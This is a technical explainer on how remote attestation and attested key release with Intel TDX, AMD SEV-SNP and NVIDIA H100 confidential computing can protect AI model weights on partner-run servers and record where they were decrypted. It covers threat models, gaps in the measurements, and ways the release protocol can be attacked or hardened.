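# Remote attestation and key release as evidence of where model weights are decrypted

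## Weights on hardware the developer does not control

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone who has a copy and knows the model's architecture can run the model without the developer, the company that trained it. The developer still has to put copies on servers owned by others, because it rents computing power from cloud providers and some customers want the model in their own buildings. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to keep the operator of such a server, the partner, from reading what runs on it. Two procedures build on these features. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed statement of the firmware and software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. In key release, a service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the statement has passed the check.

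A developer that uses remote attestation and key release wants to know which machines have decrypted its weights and whether any other machine could have done so. A log of key releases is directly relevant to the first question. The second is harder to answer because decryption on another machine might leave no entry in any log.

Such deployments are no longer unusual. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services is bringing models from Anthropic and OpenAI into customers' data centres, for organisations that face limits on processing sensitive information elsewhere. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models for customers' data centres on NVIDIA hardware with confidential computing, and the cloud company Cirrascale offers them for sites with no outside network connection. In its security plan for deployments with partner nations,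 OpenAI promises that no individual or entity will gain access to its models without its direct approval. To keep such a promise, a developer needs a way to know who can read the memory of machines it does not run.

### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Encryption on disk protects a stored copy of the weights, and encryption in transit protects a copy crossing a network, but neither protects the weights while the model is running. A GPU produces an output by multiplying the input by the weights, so it needs the actual numbers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) likewise notes that weights are files that must be decrypted before anyone can use them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and a developer, judges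 it too immature for the scale and speed of inference (running a trained model).

The decrypted copy also stays in one place for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that when the service starts, the software usually moves the weights from the server's main memory into the GPU's memory, where they stay unchanged through what may be millions of requests. Common software stores them in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone with only a raw dump of that memory can work out the layer boundaries and the values.

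On an ordinary cloud server, anyone who controls the partner's hypervisor could obtain such a dump. The hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, and it can read and write the memory of all of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds the host's operating system, other customers on the same hardware who have gained enough privilege, and people with physical access. In practice, this means system administrators, data-centre technicians, and anyone who has stolen or bought their credentials. An attacker does not always need access to the memory itself. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a device that only listened on the link between processor and GPU gathered enough data to rebuild a neural network without loss.

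Cloud providers respond with background checks, access audits and separated networks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, call these controls administrative rather than cryptographic. They restrict who may look at the machine but don't make it any less readable. A developer outside the company also has little way to check that staff follow them. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference runs without confidential computing, so it still depends on such controls.

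### The basic tools

A developer who wants to know what a remote machine is running first needs a compact way to identify software. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length string, which is 384 bits long for the function that AMD's processors use. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Engineers call a hash of loaded firmware, software or configuration a measurement, and the value that an approved component should produce a reference value. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show how it behaves. As Asad and colleagues point out, an image with a backdoor also has a valid measurement, so the person checking must already know which measurements belong to trustworthy software.

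A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*, and anybody can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. To establish whose public key it is, the checker can use a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The key that signed the certificate can have its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the checker already accepts. In a server processor, the chain runs from a key inside the individual chip up to the chip maker's root key, so a developer that knows only that root key can check a signature from a chip it has never encountered.

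A valid signature can be old. An operator could record a signed statement from a healthy machine and replay it a month later on behalf of a different machine. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, which the machine must include in what it signs. If the signed statement contains the right nonce, the machine signed it after the checker chose the number. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the resulting date rough, because the contents of a statement can be much older than its signature. For example, the machine may well have measured its software at boot, weeks before the check.

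Keys also need protection. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them under set rules without revealing them. Developers commonly encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a wrapping key that stays in the key store. The machine that runs the model needs the data key but never the wrapping key.

The last tool is the protected area itself, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Its hardware protection is meant to prevent the host from reading or changing its contents. The host is everything on the partner's server outside that area: firmware, hypervisor, operating system and administrators. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties and notes that TEEs were designed with attacks through software in mind. A confidential VM is an entire virtual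 machine that runs as a TEE. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still schedules the VM and can stop it at any time, but it can read the memory only as ciphertext.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protected area to the accelerator and encrypt the traffic between processor and GPU. Published accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that the weights are in plaintext there, protected by access controls, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. The second account is the safer one to plan on because it gives a mechanism and a reason, while Asad and Grunseid set out to measure performance and assumed the security guarantee. In both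 accounts, an administrator with only software access cannot read the weights, but if they are in plaintext, an attacker who can probe the hardware might be able to.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, gave remote attestation a common vocabulary in the RATS document by Birkholz and colleagues, also known as RFC 9334. It defines roles rather than products:

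- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to release a key.

Other roles include the endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches that the attester's hardware can produce trustworthy evidence. One organisation may fill several roles. The verifier's result can reach the relying party in different ways. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the attester first sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result (an attestation token) and presents it to relying parties as needed, perhaps more than once.

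The RATS document includes protecting a machine-learning model among its use cases. A device manufacturer wants to keep the details of a model that runs on the devices it sells from attackers, who may include its own customers. A protected environment in the device attests to the manufacturer's service, and if the check succeeds, the service releases either the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device.

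In a larger invented case of the same kind, a developer encrypts one model under one data key and sends the ciphertext to one partner, which runs the model on 200 confidential VMs, each with its own GPUs. NVIDIA's reference architecture recommends this pattern to model vendors. The model arrives fully encrypted, and the confidential VM can read the weights only after a service checks the attestation evidence. Each VM, together with its GPUs, is an attester, and a verifier compares its evidence with the reference values. The relying party is the key broker, which releases the data key when the verifier's result meets the developer's written conditions, called the release policy. The key broker also keeps a release record of each request for the key, the evidence submitted with it and the decision.

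The partner operates all 200 attesting VMs and may also run the verifier or the key broker, in which case it helps check its own machines. Every VM holds the same weights, so an attacker who reads them out of one VM has the entire model. An attacker who gets the data key does not need to break into any VM, because the ciphertext is already in the partner's storage.

### Prevention and evidence

The developer has two aims, and a system can achieve either without the other. The first is to prevent unapproved machines from decrypting the weights. The second is to have evidence, for itself or an auditor, of where the weights were decrypted.

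Suppose the key broker applies the release policy correctly to all 200 VMs but keeps its log in a file that the partner's staff can edit. Even if the weights never left the approved machines, the developer would have no convincing evidence of that. Now suppose the log is complete and nobody can alter it, but an engineer's laptop still holds a copy of the data key from the day of encryption. The weights could then be running on a 201st machine even though every log entry is true.

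Real systems have less obvious versions of the second problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that a cloud provider which hosts the key service could bypass its policies and decrypt the weights, and that an intruder in the developer's own cloud account could do so after a simple edit to the policy. An insecure backup of the weights would defeat the scheme without any use of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want developers to log every use of the key service, as evidence for tracing illicit ones. To narrow the opportunity for misuse, they also suggest that for particularly risky models the service stay offline except when an approved machine needs to decrypt.

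Evidence can also deter some misconduct. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues propose a public ledger of all code that runs in confidential services, where parties can add entries but nobody can delete them. They grant that the ledger does not stop a dishonest supplier, but it leaves a permanent record that an auditor can use to assign blame, and they expect the risk of exposure to keep most parties honest. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) likewise holds that transparency improves on naive trust without ensuring security. The deterrence argument is weaker for model weights than for a continuing service. A provider caught eavesdropping on conversations can stop and has future customers to lose, whereas nobody can recall a copied set of weights, and a thief who expects to need only one copy may accept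 being found out later.

### The adversaries

How much either aim demands depends on who is trying to get the weights. Four adversaries matter for the 200 VMs.

- A rogue administrator works for the partner and has legitimate control of the host. Without protection this person could copy a VM's memory or attach a debugging tool to it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both among the things that confidential computing protects against. It does not extend the protection to a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, so it makes a great deal of difference which systems the administrator looks after.
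- An intruder who controls the host has broken in from outside and taken over the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues set out what that position allows: reading and writing any host memory, rearranging which physical memory a VM uses, pausing or copying the VM, and impersonating the devices it talks to. AMD designed SEV-SNP against this adversary, with the aim of making most of these moves useless. The intruder has no hands in the building.
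- A partner acting with a state, or under compulsion from one, can combine powers that a single insider lacks. It commands the administrators, the technicians and whatever part of the checking it runs. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider a provider, possibly coerced by a local authority, that steers a user's requests to a TEE running a malicious variant of the service, presented as a security update. The attestation in such a case is genuine. Only the software is wrong.
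- A state with physical access can seize servers or install equipment in them, with laboratories and time at its disposal. It may or may not have the partner's consent.

The third adversary undermines an assumption behind SEV-SNP. In most clouds, the company that operates the hypervisor also owns the building. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company as the hypervisor's operator, but relies on it, as the building's owner, not to carry out invasive attacks on the chips. This is reasonable when the threat is a lone administrator or a remote intruder, but a partner under orders from its government has no reason to refrain from such attacks.

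Birkholz and colleagues note that an owner may accept devices on its own premises but refuse the same devices elsewhere, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. The developer in the example cannot make that choice, since all 200 VMs run at the partner's site. RAND's report on securing model weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, calls for TEEs to include protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels, which cover theft attempts by state-sponsored groups and by the most capable states. NVIDIA says its confidential computing does not protect against physical attack, and AMD's threat model also excludes it.

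## How a processor and a GPU prove what they are running

The key broker needs evidence about two devices before it releases the data key to one of the 200 VMs. The processor isolates the VM and signs a report on the software the VM started with. The GPU, which holds the decrypted weights while the model runs, signs a separate report on its own firmware and settings. Neither report covers the whole machine, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each have their own report format and certificate chain. The partner's host carries these reports, so a verifier has to be able to detect any change the host makes to them.

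### Intel TDX

On Intel servers, a program from Intel called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. It runs in a processor mode and a memory range that the hypervisor cannot reach, and it measures each VM. The loader measures the TDX module itself and records the module's hash and security version in hardware registers.

Attestation then takes four steps, which Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* and *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, both describe:

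1. Software in the VM passes 64 bytes of its choice to the TDX module and asks for a local report.
2. The module returns the VM's measurements, the platform's security version and the 64 bytes, together with a message authentication code (MAC). A MAC is a checksum made with a secret key. This key belongs to the platform, so only the same machine can check the code.
3. The VM sends the local report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program on the host. The enclave runs in a TEE of its own, built with Intel's older SGX technology, which is meant to keep the partner from reading its keys.
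4. The quoting enclave checks the MAC and signs the report with an attestation key. The result is a quote, which anyone can check.

A verifier is mainly interested in these fields of the quote:

- MRSEAM is the hash of the TDX module.
- MRTD is the hash of the VM's initial memory contents, typically its virtual firmware.
- RTMR0 to RTMR3 are four registers that record what happens as the VM boots: the kernel, its command-line options, the initial file system and so on.
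- REPORTDATA holds the 64 bytes that the VM supplied. They usually contain a nonce, or a hash of a public key that the VM has just created.

Software can extend an RTMR but cannot set it to a value of its choice. To record a new component with hash *d*, the module replaces the old register value *R* with SHA-384(*R* ‖ *d*), where ‖ denotes concatenation. A program that starts late in the boot therefore cannot erase the record of one that started earlier.

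The verifier also has to trace the attestation key back to Intel. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper about confidential VMs in data centres, describes how this works. A second enclave on the same host checks the quoting enclave and signs its attestation key with a platform-specific key. Intel issues a certificate for the platform key, and the chain ends at Intel's root. Since each platform has its own certificate, a developer that keeps the certificates can tell servers apart in its release record.

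The chain also depends on Intel's conduct. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's study of confidential VMs on Google Cloud, points out that Intel can derive the platform's private key. Intel could therefore sign a false quote that passes every signature check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a developer worried about a state that can pressure Intel has to account for the possibility.

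A verifier can rely on outdated information in two ways. Intel's revocation lists and version data expire 30 days after download, so a verifier that refreshes them only at expiry could accept a revoked platform for several weeks. The host can also replace the TDX module while VMs are running, for example to install a security fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the quote then contains both the module's version when the VM started (TEE_TCB_SVN) and its current version (TEE_TCB_SVN_2). A verifier that reads only TEE_TCB_SVN would miss the update.

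### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD handles measurement and signing with the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware. Outsiders can check its signed report directly, so the host doesn't need a quoting enclave.

The Secure Processor measures a VM one memory page at a time while the hypervisor loads it. Asad and colleagues describe the calculation. If *D*ᵢ is the digest after *i* pages, the next one is

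*D*ᵢ₊₁ = SHA-384(*D*ᵢ, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its access permissions).

The last digest is the launch measurement. Loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses gives a different measurement. In a common configuration, it covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, the initial file system, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files on a disk that the VM mounts later or code that the VM downloads.

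An image builder can close much of that gap with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every disk block against a tree of hashes. If the measured command line contains the hash at the top of the tree, the launch measurement covers the contents of the whole disk. Without dm-verity, the partner could in principle change the inference program without changing the kernel. The same method works on Intel.

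The AMD report also contains 64 bytes from the VM (used like Intel's REPORTDATA), an identifier for the individual chip, the VM's launch policy and several firmware versions. The policy shows whether debugging is allowed, which it must not be in production. Newer reports also show whether certain protections are active, such as a check at boot for memory modules that misreport their size or layout.

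The firmware version in a report is weak evidence if an attacker can make old firmware appear new, as was possible on AMD's earlier processors. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that those chips signed reports with one key that never changed. An attacker could load outdated firmware, exploit a known flaw to extract the key, and then sign reports with any version number. Updating the firmware did not help, because the stolen key remained valid.

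With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which depends both on a secret in the chip and on the firmware version. The method is a chain of hashes. For one layer of firmware, let *S*₂₅₅ be the secret seed and calculate

*S*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵢ), for *i* = 255, 254, and so on down.

Firmware with security version *v* receives a value calculated from *S*ᵥ, never the original seed. An attacker who takes over version 7 and wants to sign as version 10 would have to calculate *S*₁₀ from *S*₇. Because *S*₇ is *S*₁₀ hashed three times, that would mean reversing the hash function three times, which nobody knows how to do. On the processors that Shen and Qin studied, the derivation passes through the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode in turn, so the final key depends on the versions of all three.

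The verifier takes the chip identifier and firmware version from the report and asks AMD for the matching certificate. If version 7 signed a report that lists version 10, the signature check fails. An old version that reports its real number still produces a valid signature, so the verifier's policy must also set a minimum version. The design relies on the seed staying secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from first-generation SEV-SNP chips using software alone.

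Some cloud providers prefer not to reveal which chip is running a VM, so AMD lets them sign with the VLEK instead of the VCEK. The VLEK's certificate has no chip identifier. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as equivalent for showing that the hardware is genuine. With the VLEK, however, the release record would show only that a genuine AMD processor received the data key, not which one. A developer that wants to know which machines have decrypted its weights should therefore require the VCEK in its release policy.

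### The NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's published overviews leave out many details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the details by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 attached to an AMD confidential VM, and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

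During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it (secure boot) and records hashes of its firmware and configuration (measured boot). Secure boot alone is not enough because an old release with a known flaw also has a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU then combines its fused secret with some of the firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, and the device identity key signs the certificate for it. Public accounts differ on which processor inside the GPU does this work. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security because both candidates are inside the trusted boundary.

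A verifier checks an H100 as follows:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates: for the attestation key, the device identity, NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the others. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
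3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report consists of 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for that driver and that VBIOS. These are signed lists of permitted measurements. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

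*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, describes how the signed report includes the verifier's nonce, so that an old report from the same GPU will not pass.

NVIDIA supplies the firmware, the reference values and the revocation status. A successful check therefore shows that the GPU is running an NVIDIA release that NVIDIA still accepts. The developer cannot rebuild the firmware and compare hashes, because most of it is closed source.

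Gu and colleagues independently tested one effect of confidential mode. They read through the 16-megabyte range in which the host can normally see the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) with it on. The firewall evidently works for most registers, but nobody outside NVIDIA can tell whether the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA does not document them.

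After a successful check, software in the VM can switch the GPU to the ready state. Programs can run on the GPU only after this switch (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). In CENSUS's tests, the VM had to make the switch after every reboot, and the attestation report did not show the ready state. The switch helps guard against honest mistakes, but it gives an outside verifier no evidence, because a modified VM could set the GPU to ready without checking anything.

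### The encrypted session between VM and GPU

The VM and the GPU exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, and the host can observe or alter that traffic. Before attestation begins, NVIDIA's driver in the VM therefore opens a session with the GPU's firmware using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. The two sides perform a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot calculate from the public values alone.

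The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100, with separate keys for different directions of traffic and different parts of the GPU. CENSUS independently found the same number in use.

The VM uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again with a session key. It places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer, decrypts it and stores the weights in its protected memory. Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext in that memory for the GPU to compute with it, which agrees with the account by Jain and colleagues.

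The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds an authentication tag to every message, so the receiver detects any change. The sender and receiver also keep matching counters, which they use in the encryption. If the host records a message and resends it later, decryption fails because the counter has advanced. The payloads are encrypted, but Gu and colleagues found that some control information still crosses the bounce buffers unencrypted.

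### Joining the two reports

A valid quote from a confidential VM and a valid report from an H100 do not by themselves show the verifier that the VM is using that H100, because nothing in the GPU's report identifies the VM at the other end of the SPDM session. A fresh nonce does not help, because the partner can pass it to any genuine GPU it owns and return that GPU's report. The weights might then go to a different GPU with confidential mode switched off, even though the release record would contain two authentic reports.

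CENSUS explains that the GPU measures its boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the processor. The verifier uses the version number in the report to choose which manifest to download, but that number does not prove that the driver is unmodified. This is a further gap because the driver sets up the SPDM session and holds its keys, so a malicious driver could expose everything that passes through it.

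The remedy for both gaps is to rely on code inside the VM that the processor has measured. If the verifier confirms that the VM started with an approved driver and an approved attestation program, it can rely on them to open a session with the attached GPU, fetch the report from that GPU and refuse to continue if a check fails. *C8s* (2026), a system for running groups of confidential VMs, takes this approach and treats the processor as the trust anchor for the GPU. It puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report, which its verifier checks together with the processor's measurement.

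The approved program then has to tie the GPU report to the quote, and REPORTDATA is the place for it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) nests the GPU report and information about the server in this field. Because the field has room for only 64 bytes, a hash has to stand in for anything longer. A simple version would be

REPORTDATA = *H*(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *H*(*G*)),

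where *n* is the verifier's nonce, *pk* a public key that the VM has just created and *G* the complete GPU report. Anyone who substitutes another GPU report, or another public key, changes the hash. Secret Network's *Attestation report key fields* documents a related arrangement in a deployed system, with a fingerprint of the VM's TLS certificate (which identifies the VM's end of an encrypted connection) and the nonce of the GPU report. The certificate is important there. A commitment to the nonce alone would leave room for a report from a different GPU that had signed the same nonce.

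For the joint claim to hold, a verifier must establish all of the following:

1. The processor's signature leads to a root certificate of Intel or AMD that the verifier already holds, no certificate in the chain has been revoked, the firmware meets the minimum version and debugging is off.
2. The VM's measurements match the reference values, and they cover the NVIDIA driver and the program that attests the GPU as well as the kernel.
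3. REPORTDATA contains the verifier's nonce and ties the quote to the GPU evidence, either directly or through the key of the connection that delivers it.
4. The GPU's certificates lead to NVIDIA's root and remain valid, its measurements match the manifests, and it is in confidential mode. NVIDIA also offers a development mode in which performance counters, a possible source of leaks, stay readable.
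5. Each GPU that the VM uses has its own report.

The reference values in the second check take the most work. Somebody has to calculate the expected measurement before deployment, which is possible only if building the same source twice gives exactly the same file. Asad and colleagues warn that one timestamp in a program is enough to change the result. AMD removes some of this work by letting the developer sign the expected measurement in advance. The Secure Processor then will not complete the launch of any VM that does not match. The report includes a hash of the signing key, so a verifier can keep a list of approved signers instead of a list of approved measurements. The developer then has to guard the signing key as carefully as it would guard that list of measurements.

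### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to carry out the whole procedure on Google Cloud in the spring of 2025. It rented machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs through a private preview programme and started TDX confidential VMs on them. It checked quotes both by hand against Intel's certificates and through Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks a quote and returns a signed attestation token. An NVIDIA service checked the GPU reports. The signatures and certificate chains behaved as documented.

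CENSUS then tried to predict the measurements. It took a standard Ubuntu image, combined the kernel, initial file system and command line into one file, deployed the result and compared the quote with the values it had calculated.

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM (TDX module) | Not reproduced; CENSUS found no official tool for doing so |
| MRTD (virtual firmware) | Reproduced with a Google tool, but Google did not supply the firmware's source code |
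| RTMR0 | Not calculated in advance, because it varies with events during boot |
| RTMR1 | Exact match |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Zero, as expected for an image without a separate bootloader |
| Quoting enclave | Rebuilt from Intel's source code with a matching hash |

These results are good evidence about the parts that the customer builds and weaker evidence about the parts underneath. A developer could confirm that its own kernel had started. The TDX module enforces the isolation from the host, but the developer had to accept the module's hash, MRSEAM, without being able to connect it to any source code. CENSUS therefore calls MRSEAM a black box.

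The zeros also matter for the NVIDIA driver, which a script installed at first boot on CENSUS's GPU machines. An image's quote contains nothing about the driver unless the image records the installation in a register or includes the driver in a disk whose hash the boot measurements cover. CENSUS recommends dm-verity or a similar Linux mechanism.

Intel's service was supposed to verify the VM and the GPU together through composite attestation, but compatibility problems prevented this on Google Cloud, so CENSUS linked the two checks manually. A client sent a nonce, and a server program in the VM created a TLS certificate and put the nonce and the certificate's hash into REPORTDATA. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection and accepted only that certificate. The program then attested the GPU and returned NVIDIA's token over the same connection. Because the program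 also chose the GPU's nonce, the client relied on measured code in the VM even for the freshness of the GPU's report.

CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's service during its tests and reported it to Intel. It saw the bug as a reason to compare every token with the quote the client submitted. A client that skips this comparison relies on the service instead of the hardware.

Some of this has since changed. Intel (2026) now documents composite attestation for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, both on customers' own hardware and with certain cloud providers. Its TDX documentation lists Intel software for Google Cloud and support for using TDX with the H100. According to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, confidential VMs with H100s are available in three zones. The joint procedure therefore probably works on Google Cloud today, though repeating CENSUS's test would give better evidence than a list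 of supported platforms. For Microsoft's cloud, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff, proposes a common format for the joint result.

The TDX module has become less opaque, but the problem remains. Intel says its *tdx-module* repository is meant to let users review the source code and reproduce the official program. Before CENSUS's study, the GitHub user a-s-m-asadujjaman had reported in *Reproducibility of MRSEAM for Intel TDX* (2024) that a matching build requires the build date, build number and update version, which software in the VM cannot read. A verifier should still be able to compare MRSEAM with the signed versions that Intel publishes.

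Outside engineers have also examined the code. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed it for Google in 2025, using source code from Intel (*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). Their review involved more scrutiny than checking a hash, but for a developer whose partner is Google, the reviewer also operates the host.

Composite attestation combines a verdict on the VM with a verdict on the GPU, but it does not solve the problem of the driver that connects them. How the developer builds the image still determines whether the VM's measurements cover the driver.

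### What an unbroken report leaves out

The approved software might let the partner obtain the weights, for example through a remote login for the partner's administrators, even if every check succeeds, all the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen a signing key. The developer can avoid this by inspecting the software image before approving it.

Bugs are harder to exclude. An inference server accepts requests from outside, and a flaw in how it handles them could let an attacker run code in the VM or read its memory. The measurement would be the same before and after the attack. Asad and colleagues describe how an attacker who takes over the VM before it requests a report can make the report commit to a key that the attacker controls. The report would be authentic, but the data key would go to the attacker.

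Attestation is also limited because the launch measurement describes only a VM's first moments, and the VM in the example may run for weeks after it receives the data key. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, and the *Decentralized Compute* design repeats its checks while a server is running. A new report can show that the host has changed the processor's firmware, that the GPU has left confidential mode, or that measured software has recorded a new component in an RTMR. An intruder who alters only the memory of a running program would not be detected, because this changes neither the launch measurement nor the registers. A failed check also cannot withdraw the data key from a VM that already has it.

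## Releasing the decryption key to an attested machine

Before the developer sends anything to the partner, it generates a random data key *K* and encrypts the weights *M* with it. An HSM then encrypts *K* under the wrapping key *W*. The results are

*C* = Enc(*K*, *M*) and *E* = Enc(*W*, *K*).

Engineers call this envelope encryption. *C* may take up a terabyte, while *E* takes up about 100 bytes at most, so the HSM has very little to process. The developer can also replace *W* by encrypting *K* under a new key, without re-encrypting the weights.

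The partner can keep *C* almost anywhere. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the VM can carry the encrypted weights in its image, mount encrypted storage that holds them, or download them from a service after boot. *C* is useless without *K*, so the security of the weights depends on who can obtain *K*.

### The release protocol

A VM obtains *K* in six steps:

1. The VM asks the key broker for *K*, and the verifier issues a fresh nonce *n*.
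2. The VM creates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk* in its protected memory. It also collects a report *G* from its GPU, or from all of them if it has several.
3. The VM requests a quote from the processor and sends the quote, *pk* and *G* to the broker. It sets the quote's free field to REPORTDATA = *H*(*n* ‖ *pk* ‖ *H*(*G*)).
4. The verifier recalculates this hash from the nonce it issued and the *pk* and *G* it received. It compares the result with REPORTDATA, then checks the signatures and measurements.
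5. If the result meets the release policy, the HSM decrypts *E*, and the broker sends the VM *K* encrypted to *pk*.
6. The VM recovers *K* with *sk*, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted session.

If *H* is SHA-512, its output is 64 bytes long and fills REPORTDATA exactly. The formula has three terms, and leaving out any one of them makes a different attack possible:

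- Without *pk*, an attacker who controls the host's network traffic can forward a genuine quote together with a public key of its own. The broker then encrypts *K* to the attacker's key. The release record shows a normal release to an approved VM.
- Without *n*, the partner can replay an old quote. The broker's answer is still encrypted to the old VM's *pk*, so the attacker also needs the matching *sk*, perhaps from a VM it once broke into. With both, it can keep collecting new data keys for as long as the policy accepts the old measurements. The record shows a healthy VM, which may have shut down months ago.
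- Without *H*(*G*), the host can substitute the report of another genuine GPU. This endangers the weights if the VM's software leaves the GPU check to the verifier. If the approved software checks its own GPU first, the attacker gains little, but the record names the wrong GPU.

The first of these is the most serious because the attacker needs no flaw in the VM or the hardware. *K* is typically 32 bytes, and the partner already has *C*. For the same reason, the approved software should erase *K* as soon as it has decrypted the weights. An intruder who breaks in later would then have to copy out a terabyte of weights, which is much easier to notice than copying 32 bytes.

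Step 5 also exposes *K* outside the VM if the HSM sends it to the broker in plaintext, because anyone who can read the broker's memory can then copy it. The developer can avoid this by having the HSM encrypt *K* directly to *pk*, or reduce the risk by running the broker in its own confidential VM.

Some products issue an attestation token after the check and require it for the release. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the broker returns a token to the VM once the evidence passes, and the VM presents it when requesting a particular secret. The token should expire quickly because the machine's state can change while it is still valid. Someone could also steal the token, so in the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the broker encrypts the secret using a temporary public key taken from the VM's evidence. A thief with only the token could not decrypt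 *K*.

The same draft has an optional field for whether the evidence from the processor, the VM and the GPUs is provably linked, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A broker that needs the link must therefore refuse to release the key when the field is missing or "unknown". Intel describes its composite attestation as collecting independent evidence from the VM and the GPU, so a developer using it should check that the developer's own software creates the link. Intel's newer policy language helps with this because a rule can test how the claims from one kind of attestation relate to those from another.

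### NVIDIA's reference architecture

The most detailed public design for this use is NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own virtual machines, dated June 2026. It covers inference only, and divides the work among several parties. These are the ones that matter most for the weights, as NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes them:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
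|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, contents of the VM image, encryption of the weights, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, data stores or operational logs |
| Platform operator (the partner) | Servers, firmware, VM launch, networking, storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy, configuration of the key store and HSM | Administration of the host or the VMs, by default |
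| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation client, measurement tools | Production model keys, unless it explicitly runs the release service |
| Enterprise data owner | Who may use the service, what it may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys |

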